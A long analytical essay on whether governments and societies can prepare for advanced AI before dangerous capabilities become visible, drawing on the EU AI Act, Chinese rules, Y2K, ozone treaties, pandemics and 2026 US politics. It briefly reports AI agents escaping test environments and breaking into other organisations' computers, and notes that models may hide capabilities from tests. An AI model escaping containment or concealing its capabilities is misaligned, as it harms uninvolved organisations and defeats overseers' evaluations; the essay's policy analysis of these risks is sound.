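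China's regulators finished their synthetic media rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules nominally covered machine-written text, but officials soon judged them inadequate, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). Regulators had written them with deepfakes in mind, and a label that warns viewers about a fake video is much less useful on chatbot text. The rules also applied only to online services. By April 2023 the regulators had drafted new rules for almost the same set of systems.

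Officials created the algorithm registry for recommendation algorithms, then kept it and required filings under both later sets of rules. In this database, developers report how they trained an algorithm and assess its security. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each new regulation easier to build.

Officials also learned from running the registry. In their first meetings with companies about the filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff had to explain their systems in metaphors. The registry had been running for about a year when the regulators drafted their rules for chatbots.

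### The EU draft that left out general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 to fulfil a promise Ursula von der Leyen had made before becoming its president in 2019. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) also mentions requests from the European Parliament and national leaders, who had called for urgency about AI as early as 2017. By 2020 the leaders were worried about opaque, biased and unpredictable systems, some of which were already in use.

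*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reports that the draft adapted its system of checks from EU product safety law. That law assumes that a product has a purpose. The draft would place strict duties on software for screening job applicants but not on a spam filter. A large language model could be part of either, so the draft had no obvious place for it.

Risto Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, helped shape the rules that filled this gap. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that the institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia added the first article on general-purpose AI while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. The article mostly exempted such systems.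 A company that adapted one for a high-risk use would be responsible for it, but the original developer would not.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) objected that this would burden small European firms with checking models they could not inspect. It recommended that developers assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and submit to an outside check before selling them. Its evidence was visible to anyone who followed the field. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs, and a chatbot built on it had told a person to commit suicide. Also in May 2022, member states discussed a French text that defined general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

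EU ministers agreed their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Under that position, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones, according to a Council press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). Member states left the details of developers' duties to the Commission, which would decide how to apply the requirements after a consultation and a study of the likely effects.

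The following March, Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was forcing European rule-makers to rethink their plans. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also says it caught them off guard. Uuk counters that ChatGPT revealed nothing new about the gap and only made it politically impossible to ignore. He has an interest in saying so, but the documents from 2021 and 2022 support his claim that the gap was already known. They also show that the early warnings had achieved little, since sixteen months after the consultation the Council had agreed only on a placeholder.

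In June 2023 the Parliament proposed a separate set of duties for the models behind such systems. That November, Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected binding rules for these models and asked that developers regulate themselves, as Fortune (2023) reported. France and Germany had young model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal in December anyway. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, including against deliberate attacks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. The deal did not include the outside check before sale that the institute had asked for.

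The draft was therefore badly incomplete, but it gave legislators something to amend once a policy window opened. The Commission published its first policy paper on AI legislation in February 2020, and negotiators agreed the Act 46 months later. If the Commission had started in December 2022, the same pace would have led to agreement in about October 2026. Urgency would probably have shortened this, but even a much quicker process would likely have taken longer than the year spent amending the existing bill.

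Some of what remains from the early drafts has been less helpful. The Council's text of December 2022 excluded systems used only for research and development, when few people imagined that a model might break into other companies' computers during a test. The final Act contains a similar exemption, which may now put such incidents beyond the Commission's reach. If the Commission does investigate, it can use the AI Office, which the Act established and which had more than 125 staff by July 2026.

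### Preparing for one technology and using it for another

A defender of the strong form could accept all five histories and still argue that institutions prepared for what they saw, as the premise predicts. News feeds, face-swap videos and faulty facial recognition were all visible AI, and specialists could see GPT-3 two years before most people had heard of a chatbot.

That reply works only if these systems count as precursors of the ones that worry people now. GPT-3 does, but an app that ranks news stories is not a weaker version of a model that breaks into networks. China's registry was still useful when language models arrived. So *u*, the readiness gained in a year when neither a capability nor a close precursor is visible, can be above zero even if officials never think about the capability, because they build some readiness by accident while dealing with something else.

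These policies mostly sped up later work, and that kind of preparation looks useless until the systems appear. Almost none of them would have stopped a dangerous model in 2022. They are also poor evidence of how well the public understood AI, since few voters had heard of the OECD principles or NIST's framework.

### Computers and the year 2000

Institutions outside AI have sometimes prepared on a much larger scale for a harm that had not yet happened. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and might therefore read 2000 as 1900. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but for two decades hardly anyone acted. The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager revived the warning in a computing magazine in 1993. The US government's auditors added the problem to their high-risk list in 1997, and President Bill Clinton appointed a council to coordinate repairs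 in February 1998. That October, Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their readiness. The Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend a total of about $100 billion on the problem.

The mobilisation against the Y2K bug came late but before any disaster. It was possible because people could see the fault before the harm occurred. Anyone could set a test machine's clock forward and watch the software fail. Some failures came early, when shops' card readers rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. The problem also had an exact date and an agreed solution, and a company could fix its own software without waiting for a treaty. Of these advantages, advanced AI offers only the test, and only in part, because evaluators can't try out a dangerous capability in a laboratory until a model has it.

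Nobody knows how much of the money was well spent. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems. Defenders of the effort answer that those places depended less on old software and could use repairs that others had already paid for. The dispute may never be settled, because New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the effort had succeeded or been unnecessary.

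### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had measured any damage, the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on the theory, and countries began negotiating a treaty in the early 1980s.

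In March 1985, two months before British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s, governments signed the Vienna Convention. It committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. In September 1987, after that report, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

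Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole was the reason governments moved from an empty treaty to a serious one. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it was not. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and Benedick wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left it out of their discussions. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole, though still unexplained, had changed the mood of the talks by making people more willing to act before they were certain.

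The earlier work was important on either account. In 1985 the negotiators had already agreed to continue towards a protocol on CFCs, so they had a forum, a body of research and colleagues they knew. Two and a half years is very quick for a treaty that restricts a whole industry. Within about two weeks of the signing, an expedition reported strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole. This clearly influenced governments, which agreed in 1990 to phase the gases out altogether. The protocol made this easier because it lets the parties tighten existing limits without each ratifying a new treaty.

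### Pandemic plans

In October 2019 a group of American and British institutions published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021 the United States had reported about 250 deaths from COVID-19 per 100,000 people, South Korea about 11 and New Zealand about one.

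A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between pandemic preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. A later study in *BMJ Global Health*, some of whose authors had worked on the index, found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores after adjusting for age and poor reporting. The scores probably measured real capacity in laboratories, plans and legal powers, but they could not predict whether leaders would use it.

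Recent experience of an outbreak seems to have helped countries more than a high preparedness score. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea, and officials struggled to test and trace patients. Legislators then let the government approve new tests quickly in an emergency and gave it wider powers to trace contacts. In December 2019 the country's disease control agency rehearsed its response to an unknown pneumonia arriving from China. When COVID-19 reached South Korea, officials met test manufacturers while the country had only four confirmed cases, and approved the first test about a week later. Taiwan, which had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS in 2003, also kept deaths very low in the first two years of the pandemic.

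Such experience is neither necessary nor always enough. New Zealand did well against COVID-19 without a comparable outbreak to learn from, though it is a remote island country that could close its borders. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and still had far more COVID-19 deaths per head than South Korea. But on the whole the comparison supports the weak form of the premise, because SARS and MERS were close precursors to COVID-19 and the countries that had seen them at home tended to prepare better.

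Britain planned carefully for a pandemic it had not seen. In 2016 its government rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak, and the exercise showed that hospitals and care homes would not cope. Officials had not acted on many of the lessons by 2020. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### What lasts and what goes out of date

These cases suggest which kinds of early work are still useful when the real danger turns out differently from what people expected.

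| Early work | Example | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Korean law on emergency tests | Officials used it within weeks of the first case |
| Trained staff and routines | China's algorithm registry | Regulators reused it for two more sets of rules |
| Drafted options | EU text on general-purpose AI | Legislators rewrote it and passed it |
| A process for revising limits | Montreal Protocol | Governments tightened it repeatedly |
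| Exercises | Korean and British rehearsals | Useful in South Korea, mostly ignored in Britain |
| Detailed rules for a guessed technology | Chinese labels for deepfakes, American chip limits | Officials had to replace or extend them within about a year |

The kinds of preparation that last have little to do with predicting the technology. A power to demand information from developers works whether the next danger is a chatbot or an agent that runs a laboratory. The rules that aged worst were tied to a specific product or number. Even the general texts contained guesses. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2022 list of influential general-purpose systems included AlphaStar, a program for playing the video game StarCraft II, alongside the language models that turned out to matter.

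Even lasting preparations need maintenance. A trained team is useful only while the government keeps funding it, and a rehearsal helps only if someone fixes the faults it finds. Detailed rules can't always wait, because companies can't comply with vague ones. The sensible compromise is to fix the powers early and leave the details in a document that officials can change quickly. The EU did this in 2024, when it told the new AI Office to organise a code of practice instead of writing every duty into the AI Act. Nearly a thousand organisations and experts helped draft the code.

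### Rules that wait for a measurement

Some rules also don't depend on predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Legislators, companies or states can agree in advance on a measurable condition and on what must happen when a system meets it. Until then, the rule imposes almost no burden. Agreeing may be easier while the condition seems distant and nobody knows whose product will meet it first.

Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, promising stronger security and tighter limits on use once a model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company applied those measures to its new model Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It had worked out much of its response before the capability existed. The case shows that such rules can work, but because Anthropic set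 the threshold, ran the tests and could revise the policy, the case does not show that the rules would bind a company that wanted to avoid them.

A later version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. Developers can count operations before training is finished.

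However, a fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. By one 2025 estimate, these improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about a tenth as many two years later, and the new model would fall below the threshold. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold and add individual models, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to risks that the threshold doesn't capture.

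A capability test avoids this problem, but it works only if someone has access to the model, the test is hard enough, and the model doesn't hide what it can do. Governments that use such a trigger therefore don't have to predict when a capability will arrive, but they still have to build the expertise to recognise it.

### Preparation that cannot be put off

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case for preparing before advanced AI exists, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They argue mainly against the view that people should leave every problem except controlling AI to a future superintelligence because it could solve those problems better. Most of their arguments also apply to the view that society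 should wait until the danger is visible.

Their first reply is that some dangers arrive before the superintelligence that is supposed to help with them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the superintelligence too.

Other opportunities close early. Treaties and institutions take years to establish, officials need time to learn, and elections happen on fixed dates however fast the technology moves. Governments are also now setting precedents, such as those on autonomous weapons, that may last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed share of its benefits to a gamble on getting all or none of them, but once one country has it, that country has no reason to share.

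This last argument holds that visibility, which usually helps people agree by showing them the danger, would here make agreement harder because they could also see who would lose by it. The bargain may be unrealistic, because the two governments would have to trust a promise that the winner would later have every reason to break. Forethought accepts that making such commitments credible would be very hard.

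MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare selectively. They see little value in having people search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, or in detailed work on nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They prefer measures that would help with many problems, such as letting civil servants use advanced AI and hiring more technical experts. They would also like governments to agree on a signal that the rapid change has begun, perhaps the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers, because each step may otherwise look too small to justify a response. That point would be hard for outsiders to detect, since only a few companies would have the evidence.

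They argue that little would be lost by doing much of this work, even if the intelligence explosion never comes. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the door. The comparison suits cheap measures best, because expensive ones would waste more resources if the alarm were false.

### The cost of mobilising too early

In 2023, when newspapers everywhere were suddenly covering the risk of extinction from AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that the people raising the alarm had succeeded too soon. He thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 people would have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The politicians and scientists who had spoken up would look silly, and it would be harder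 to win them back just as the real danger began.

He did not conclude that the warnings were a mistake. He wanted campaigners to say plainly that they did not know the date, to explain why some choices could not wait, and to work with researchers who study AI's present harms, who might appear to have been right instead.

One reader answered that even if the danger was decades away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would feel misled. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. But another reader expected people to enjoy using the impressive systems, see no disaster, and conclude that the pessimists had delayed something wonderful.

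For a while the second reader seemed right. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. By then OpenAI had begun to cite its own caution over GPT-2 as an example of worrying too much.

By autumn 2026 the first reader's view had held up better. AI agents had escaped from test environments, Trump was asking companies to police themselves, and more Americans than a year earlier thought AI did more harm than good. But this doesn't fairly test the warning, which was about a world where AI improved slowly. In reality, new systems kept giving people new reasons to worry before they could forget the old ones.

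France's pandemic stockpile shrank after a false alarm. In 2009 the country ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against swine flu, which turned out to be mild, and fewer than one in ten people took it. Critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for wasting public money. The state had about a billion surgical masks at the time and 117 million when COVID-19 arrived. The number fell partly because a later decision made employers responsible for their own supplies, but ministers also had little reason to defend a stockpile that had been ridiculed. Legal powers and drafted plans cost much less to keep through a false alarm, so a government that is unsure when a danger will arrive has good reason to begin with those.

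## What are the risks of waiting until capabilities are visible?

A government that waits until it can see a dangerous capability will seldom pay for a false alarm, the way France did when it bought swine flu vaccine. But critics raise six main objections to waiting. Most of them are compatible with the weak form of the premise, because a society can prepare fastest for what it sees and still start too late.

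### Will anyone recognise the moment?

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when they began to cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, attributes this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm, glances at the others and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

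He uses this to argue against waiting. People will not act on AGI until a sign that everyone accepts makes it socially safe to act. Every sign before AGI itself will be open to dispute, so a society that waits for an undisputed one will act too late or never.

Even the people closest to a breakthrough have misjudged how near it was. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Milestones are also ambiguous, because the first impressive things machines do tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned more about chess than about AGI.

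Yudkowsky also doubts that a clear sign would help much. He proposes a "law of continued failure", under which a government that has handled a danger badly in many ways at once will not handle it well after the next shock. If he is right, *v* is low as well as *u*.

The main reply is *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace accepts that people hide their fear, but she doesn't think alarms cure this or that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks groups usually become cautious gradually. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another goes to look, and a few brave people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, grew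 this way. A few worried about particular experiments, and the concern spread until it led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

Events since 2017 favour Grace's account of how people act. British ministers, American legislators and the world's central bankers all responded to AI without any sign that everyone accepted. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. People once thought that AGI would be imminent when a machine could play Go, pass a Turing test, make art or drive a car. AI has since done all of these, but few people concluded from any of them that AGI was imminent, according to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*. In July 2026 Toby Ord put his median date for AI capable of taking over the world at 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go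 wrong*).

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", milestones that would warn of human-level AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that this works only if there is ample time between these milestones and AGI.

Grace's more useful point is that someone has to build a real alarm. A university writes its evacuation rule before there is any smoke, so nobody looks scared for writing it. Rules that impose duties once an AI system reaches a certain test result or amount of computing are alarms of this kind. A government that intends to wait could answer much of Yudkowsky's objection by announcing what it is waiting for and what it will do then.

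### Can a law arrive in time?

Even after everyone recognises a danger, governments need time to draft, pass and enforce a law. If a catastrophic capability follows its first visible precursor before they can do this, the law will come too late.

The table shows how long some measures took and how much AI would progress in that time at the pace of 2024–25. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast. The last column uses a scenario from Ord in which AI helps to improve AI, so five years of progress happen in one.

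| Measure and starting point | Delay | Progress meanwhile, at twice the pace | At five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Claude Fable 5, from its release | 3 days | 6 days | 15 days |
| Executive Order 14409, from the announcement of Mythos Preview | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 9 months |
| Chinese rules for generative AI, from ChatGPT's release | under 9 months | under 18 months | under 4 years |
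| US Oil Pollution Act, from the Exxon Valdez spill | 17 months | nearly 3 years | 7 years |
| EU duties for the most capable models, from Parliament's proposal to enforcement | 3 years 2 months | over 6 years | nearly 16 years |

The two fastest measures came from officials who already had the power to act, and the executive order created only a voluntary scheme. New American legislation will probably be much slower. The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI laws now looked much more likely, and that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. But as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, President Trump can veto any federal bill. With those seats and every member voting, Democrats would need at least 11 senators and 29 representatives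 from outside the party to override him. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters backed. Without Trump's signature or those extra votes, Democrats may have to wait for a new president in January 2029.

Society may still have time to prepare after a capability becomes visible, because the capability could take years to change the world. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would still be applying for entry-level jobs, because running a large company takes experience, relationships and trust. He estimates that it might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. This is somewhat reassuring about the economy but much less so about hacking, because Mythos Preview found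 thousands of software flaws in a few weeks without first building up years of work experience.

### How fast can an economy adjust?

In 2023 some people who wanted slower AI progress made a similar argument about the whole economy. They said that an economy can absorb new technology only at a limited rate, because students spend three to six years at university, workers stay in jobs for years and large public projects can take a decade. Beyond that rate, they argued, better AI brings no extra benefit but causes more harm, such as sudden unemployment and fraud. They concluded that AI was already advancing faster than this limit and that developers should slow down. One proposal would have limited growth in the computing used for the largest training runs to 58% a year. At that rate OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in March 2029, six years later than it did.

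The claim that faster progress brings no extra benefit is hard to defend. A company that has not adopted one model can skip to its successor, just as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones, so not every model needs its own adjustment period. Many users would also benefit from a better model within weeks. Nobody had measured how long economies need to absorb a chatbot, and the estimate of five to ten years was an intuition.

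The case against waiting is stronger for harms than for adoption. A company can skip a model and adopt a later one, but a worker who loses a job needs time to retrain, and American voters can't bring an election forward. Iterative deployment is supposed to give people time to adjust between releases, yet less than four months separated ChatGPT from GPT-4, and about two months separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5.

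Even under the slowdown proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the limit is anywhere near what the 2023 argument supposed, that plan exceeds it many times over.

### Do people get used to each step?

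People may judge each new system against the last one, so no single step looks alarming. If most releases cause no disaster, people may also come to expect that later ones won't either. Gradual release could then leave them calm about a system that would have alarmed them a few years earlier.

Polls don't show a steady decline in concern about AI. Pew's measure of Americans' concern barely changed between 2023 and 2026, through dozens of AI releases. Gallup's fell until 2025, which fits with people getting used to AI, but it recovered most of the loss the following year.

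Voters did not behave as if they had grown used to AI either. In a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although more said this of corruption, the cost of living and other issues. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Both results partly reflect anger about electricity bills and construction, so they are weak evidence about whether a new capability would still shock people.

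A better test would compare people who watched a capability improve in small steps with people who saw only the final version. It would also include officials, because they could get used to incidents that still frighten the public.

Grace suggests that people who fear reacting too late, like the frog in slowly heating water, decide now which development will make them act. Yudkowsky asks more of researchers who plan to work on AI safety later. He says they should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can with current knowledge, and publish it even if it is bad, so that putting the work off does not become a habit.

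### Users, revenue and campaign money

Releasing an AI system can entrench the technology in Collingridge's sense. Customers come to depend on the system, and the revenue can pay for lobbying, so politicians find restrictions harder to impose than they would have before the release.

A widely used system is hard to withdraw, partly because its users often have good reasons to keep it. They can also start to object very quickly. The American government restricted Fable 5 only three days after its general release, and cybersecurity experts still wanted it back, with good reason.

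Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor.

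AI money also funded the side that wants stronger safeguards, through Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic. By late June, groups that favoured more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favoured fewer, according to Fortune (2026). The industry was still far ahead in fundraising, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (July 2026).

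AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats, with mixed results. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

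The networks seem to have become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some of the published win rates are misleading because super PACs can back candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats for crypto and AI money in the first twelve competitive races called. Most of that money came from crypto, though, and the Democrats' landslide would have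 defeated many Republican candidates regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

The industry had already failed in Congress in 2025, when members of both parties twice blocked attempts to limit state AI laws, according to the news site NOTUS. Its spending may even have helped its opponents by making AI a more visible issue for voters, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed. The industry could still become entrenched, because companies can also influence governments by threatening to invest elsewhere. That threat may have weighed more with British ministers than any campaign donation could. But the 2026 elections are evidence against the idea that a few years of revenue are enough to protect AI companies from regulation.

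### A demonstration also reaches rivals

Christiano's proposal faces the objection that evidence of a capability spurs competitors, and the same objection applies to any public demonstration. If rivals speed up, the dangerous system arrives sooner. Society then has less time to prepare, although visibility was supposed to help it use that time better.

Before ChatGPT came out, Google had built a chatbot but released it only to small groups of testers. It announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google already had most of the technology, so ChatGPT seems to have mainly changed its priorities.

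The harm from delaying visibility depends on how much people prepare for systems they can't yet see. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away, and that preparation reduces the societal part of the risk at a rate of 0.20 a year with a precursor visible and 0.02 a year without one. A developer could show the precursor now or keep it secret for two years. Showing it now is better unless doing so brings the dangerous system forward by more than 1.8 years. If the rate without a visible precursor is instead 0.10 a year, the limit falls to one year. These rates are illustrative, but they imply that people who believe most strongly that society prepares only for what it can see should be the most willing to accept some racing in exchange for visibility.

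A demonstration of advanced AI could lead one state to attack another, as well as speed up a race between them. Ord argues that if the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. Secrecy would not reliably prevent this, because a government may fear a suspected hidden programme more than one it can inspect. Keeping training methods private may limit the commercial race, but it does little to reassure a rival government that fears the capability itself.

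### Who agreed to the experiment?

In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems and explains that it believes in gradual iterative deployment. No regulator would accept this. Before selling a drug to the public, a company has to show that it is safe and effective in trials on informed volunteers. Mizrahi argues that AI companies should carry the same burden of proof because they impose comparable risks on people who never agreed to them.

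Ord applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He thinks anyone who imposes such a risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. He also thinks building superintelligence would be extremely hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

One weakness of the drug analogy is that some effects of AI appear only at scale. A trial on a few thousand volunteers can show whether a chatbot harms its users, but not what happens to an election when everyone has one. Mizrahi's example partly allows for this, since drug companies keep studying a medicine after it goes on sale.

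Keeping a system private doesn't solve the problem of consent either. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 entered the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. People can't agree or object to a risk they have never heard of, and the voters who rejected data centres could do so only because they knew about them. Lack of consent is therefore a strong objection to releasing a poorly tested system to everyone, and a stronger one to building a catastrophic system. It is also a reason to show people what a system can do before it affects them.

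### Sleepwalk bias

Most of these objections assume that people will respond slowly or badly. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters make this assumption too readily. He used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Other forecasters predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail in 2000.

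Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The other is that people confuse warnings, which are about what will happen if nobody acts, with predictions, which should allow for action. He added that optimism can also be self-defeating, because people who expect others to prevent a disaster may do less themselves.

Critics pointed to disasters that people had foreseen but failed to prevent, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. One also argued that the Cold War shouldn't count as a success of foresight, because it ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than others expect.

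Settling this would require a fair sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which nobody in the debate had. Even that sample would leave out the worst cases, because no one would be left to record human extinction. Schubert's idea is most relevant to dangers that people can see in time and do something about. It is a good reason to doubt that habituation or lobbying will stop people from acting, but it doesn't help if the signs are unclear or people have too little time to act.

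### A deal between the United States and China

Ord is optimistic for a more specific reason. He thinks self-preservation may persuade the United States and China to forgo superintelligence once their leaders believe that their own families and countries are in danger. Many people think the two countries would never agree to this, but he argues that they are imagining leaders who still find the danger abstract. If progress is gradual, leaders will see directly in later systems what people now have to infer from arguments.

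Each government would also need to check that the other was keeping its word. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear bombers by sawing them in half and pulling the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments might destroy equal numbers of AI chips in the same way, inspect data centres or require chips that report their location. Verification can be simple, as it was with the bombers, but it may not be simple for AI chips, which are much easier to hide.

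Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time, so his argument depends on advance preparation as well as visible danger. Frightened leaders might want an agreement, but they could sign one quickly only if someone had already worked out how to verify it.

Waiting also depends on gradual progress, as Ord recognises. With cars and guns, people had weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. If AI begins to improve itself and progress jumps, there could be no warning shots to frighten leaders into acting in time. A company that pulled far ahead would also have less reason to accept limits.

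### What would change their minds?

Both the critics of waiting and the optimists make claims that later events could count against.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| No agreed sign will come before AGI | After one event, leading researchers and major governments agree that AGI is near, and act |
| Law comes too late | A binding law follows a visible precursor and governs the next dangerous model before anyone deploys it |
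| Gradual release dulls concern | Concern rises with each stronger system, even without an accident |
| Release makes control harder | Legislators put costly limits on a product with many millions of users, and keep them |
| Demonstrations speed up rivals | Rivals' spending and release dates stay the same after a striking demonstration |
| Concern and action build up gradually (Grace) | Evidence of danger grows for years while official action stalls |
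| People act on dangers they can see (Schubert) | In a fair sample of past warnings, people usually failed to act on a visible danger they could have prevented |
| Visible danger makes a US–China deal plausible (Ord) | Both governments publicly accept the danger and still refuse to negotiate limits |

The objection about consent is moral, so no forecast can refute it, but a fair vote in which most people accepted the risk would largely answer it.

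The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be an early test of how fast a legislature can respond. If it passes mandatory testing of new models and Trump signs the law, the critics will have been too pessimistic. If two more years go by with only voluntary pledges, even though AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers and most voters favour rules, Grace and Schubert's view will be much harder to defend.
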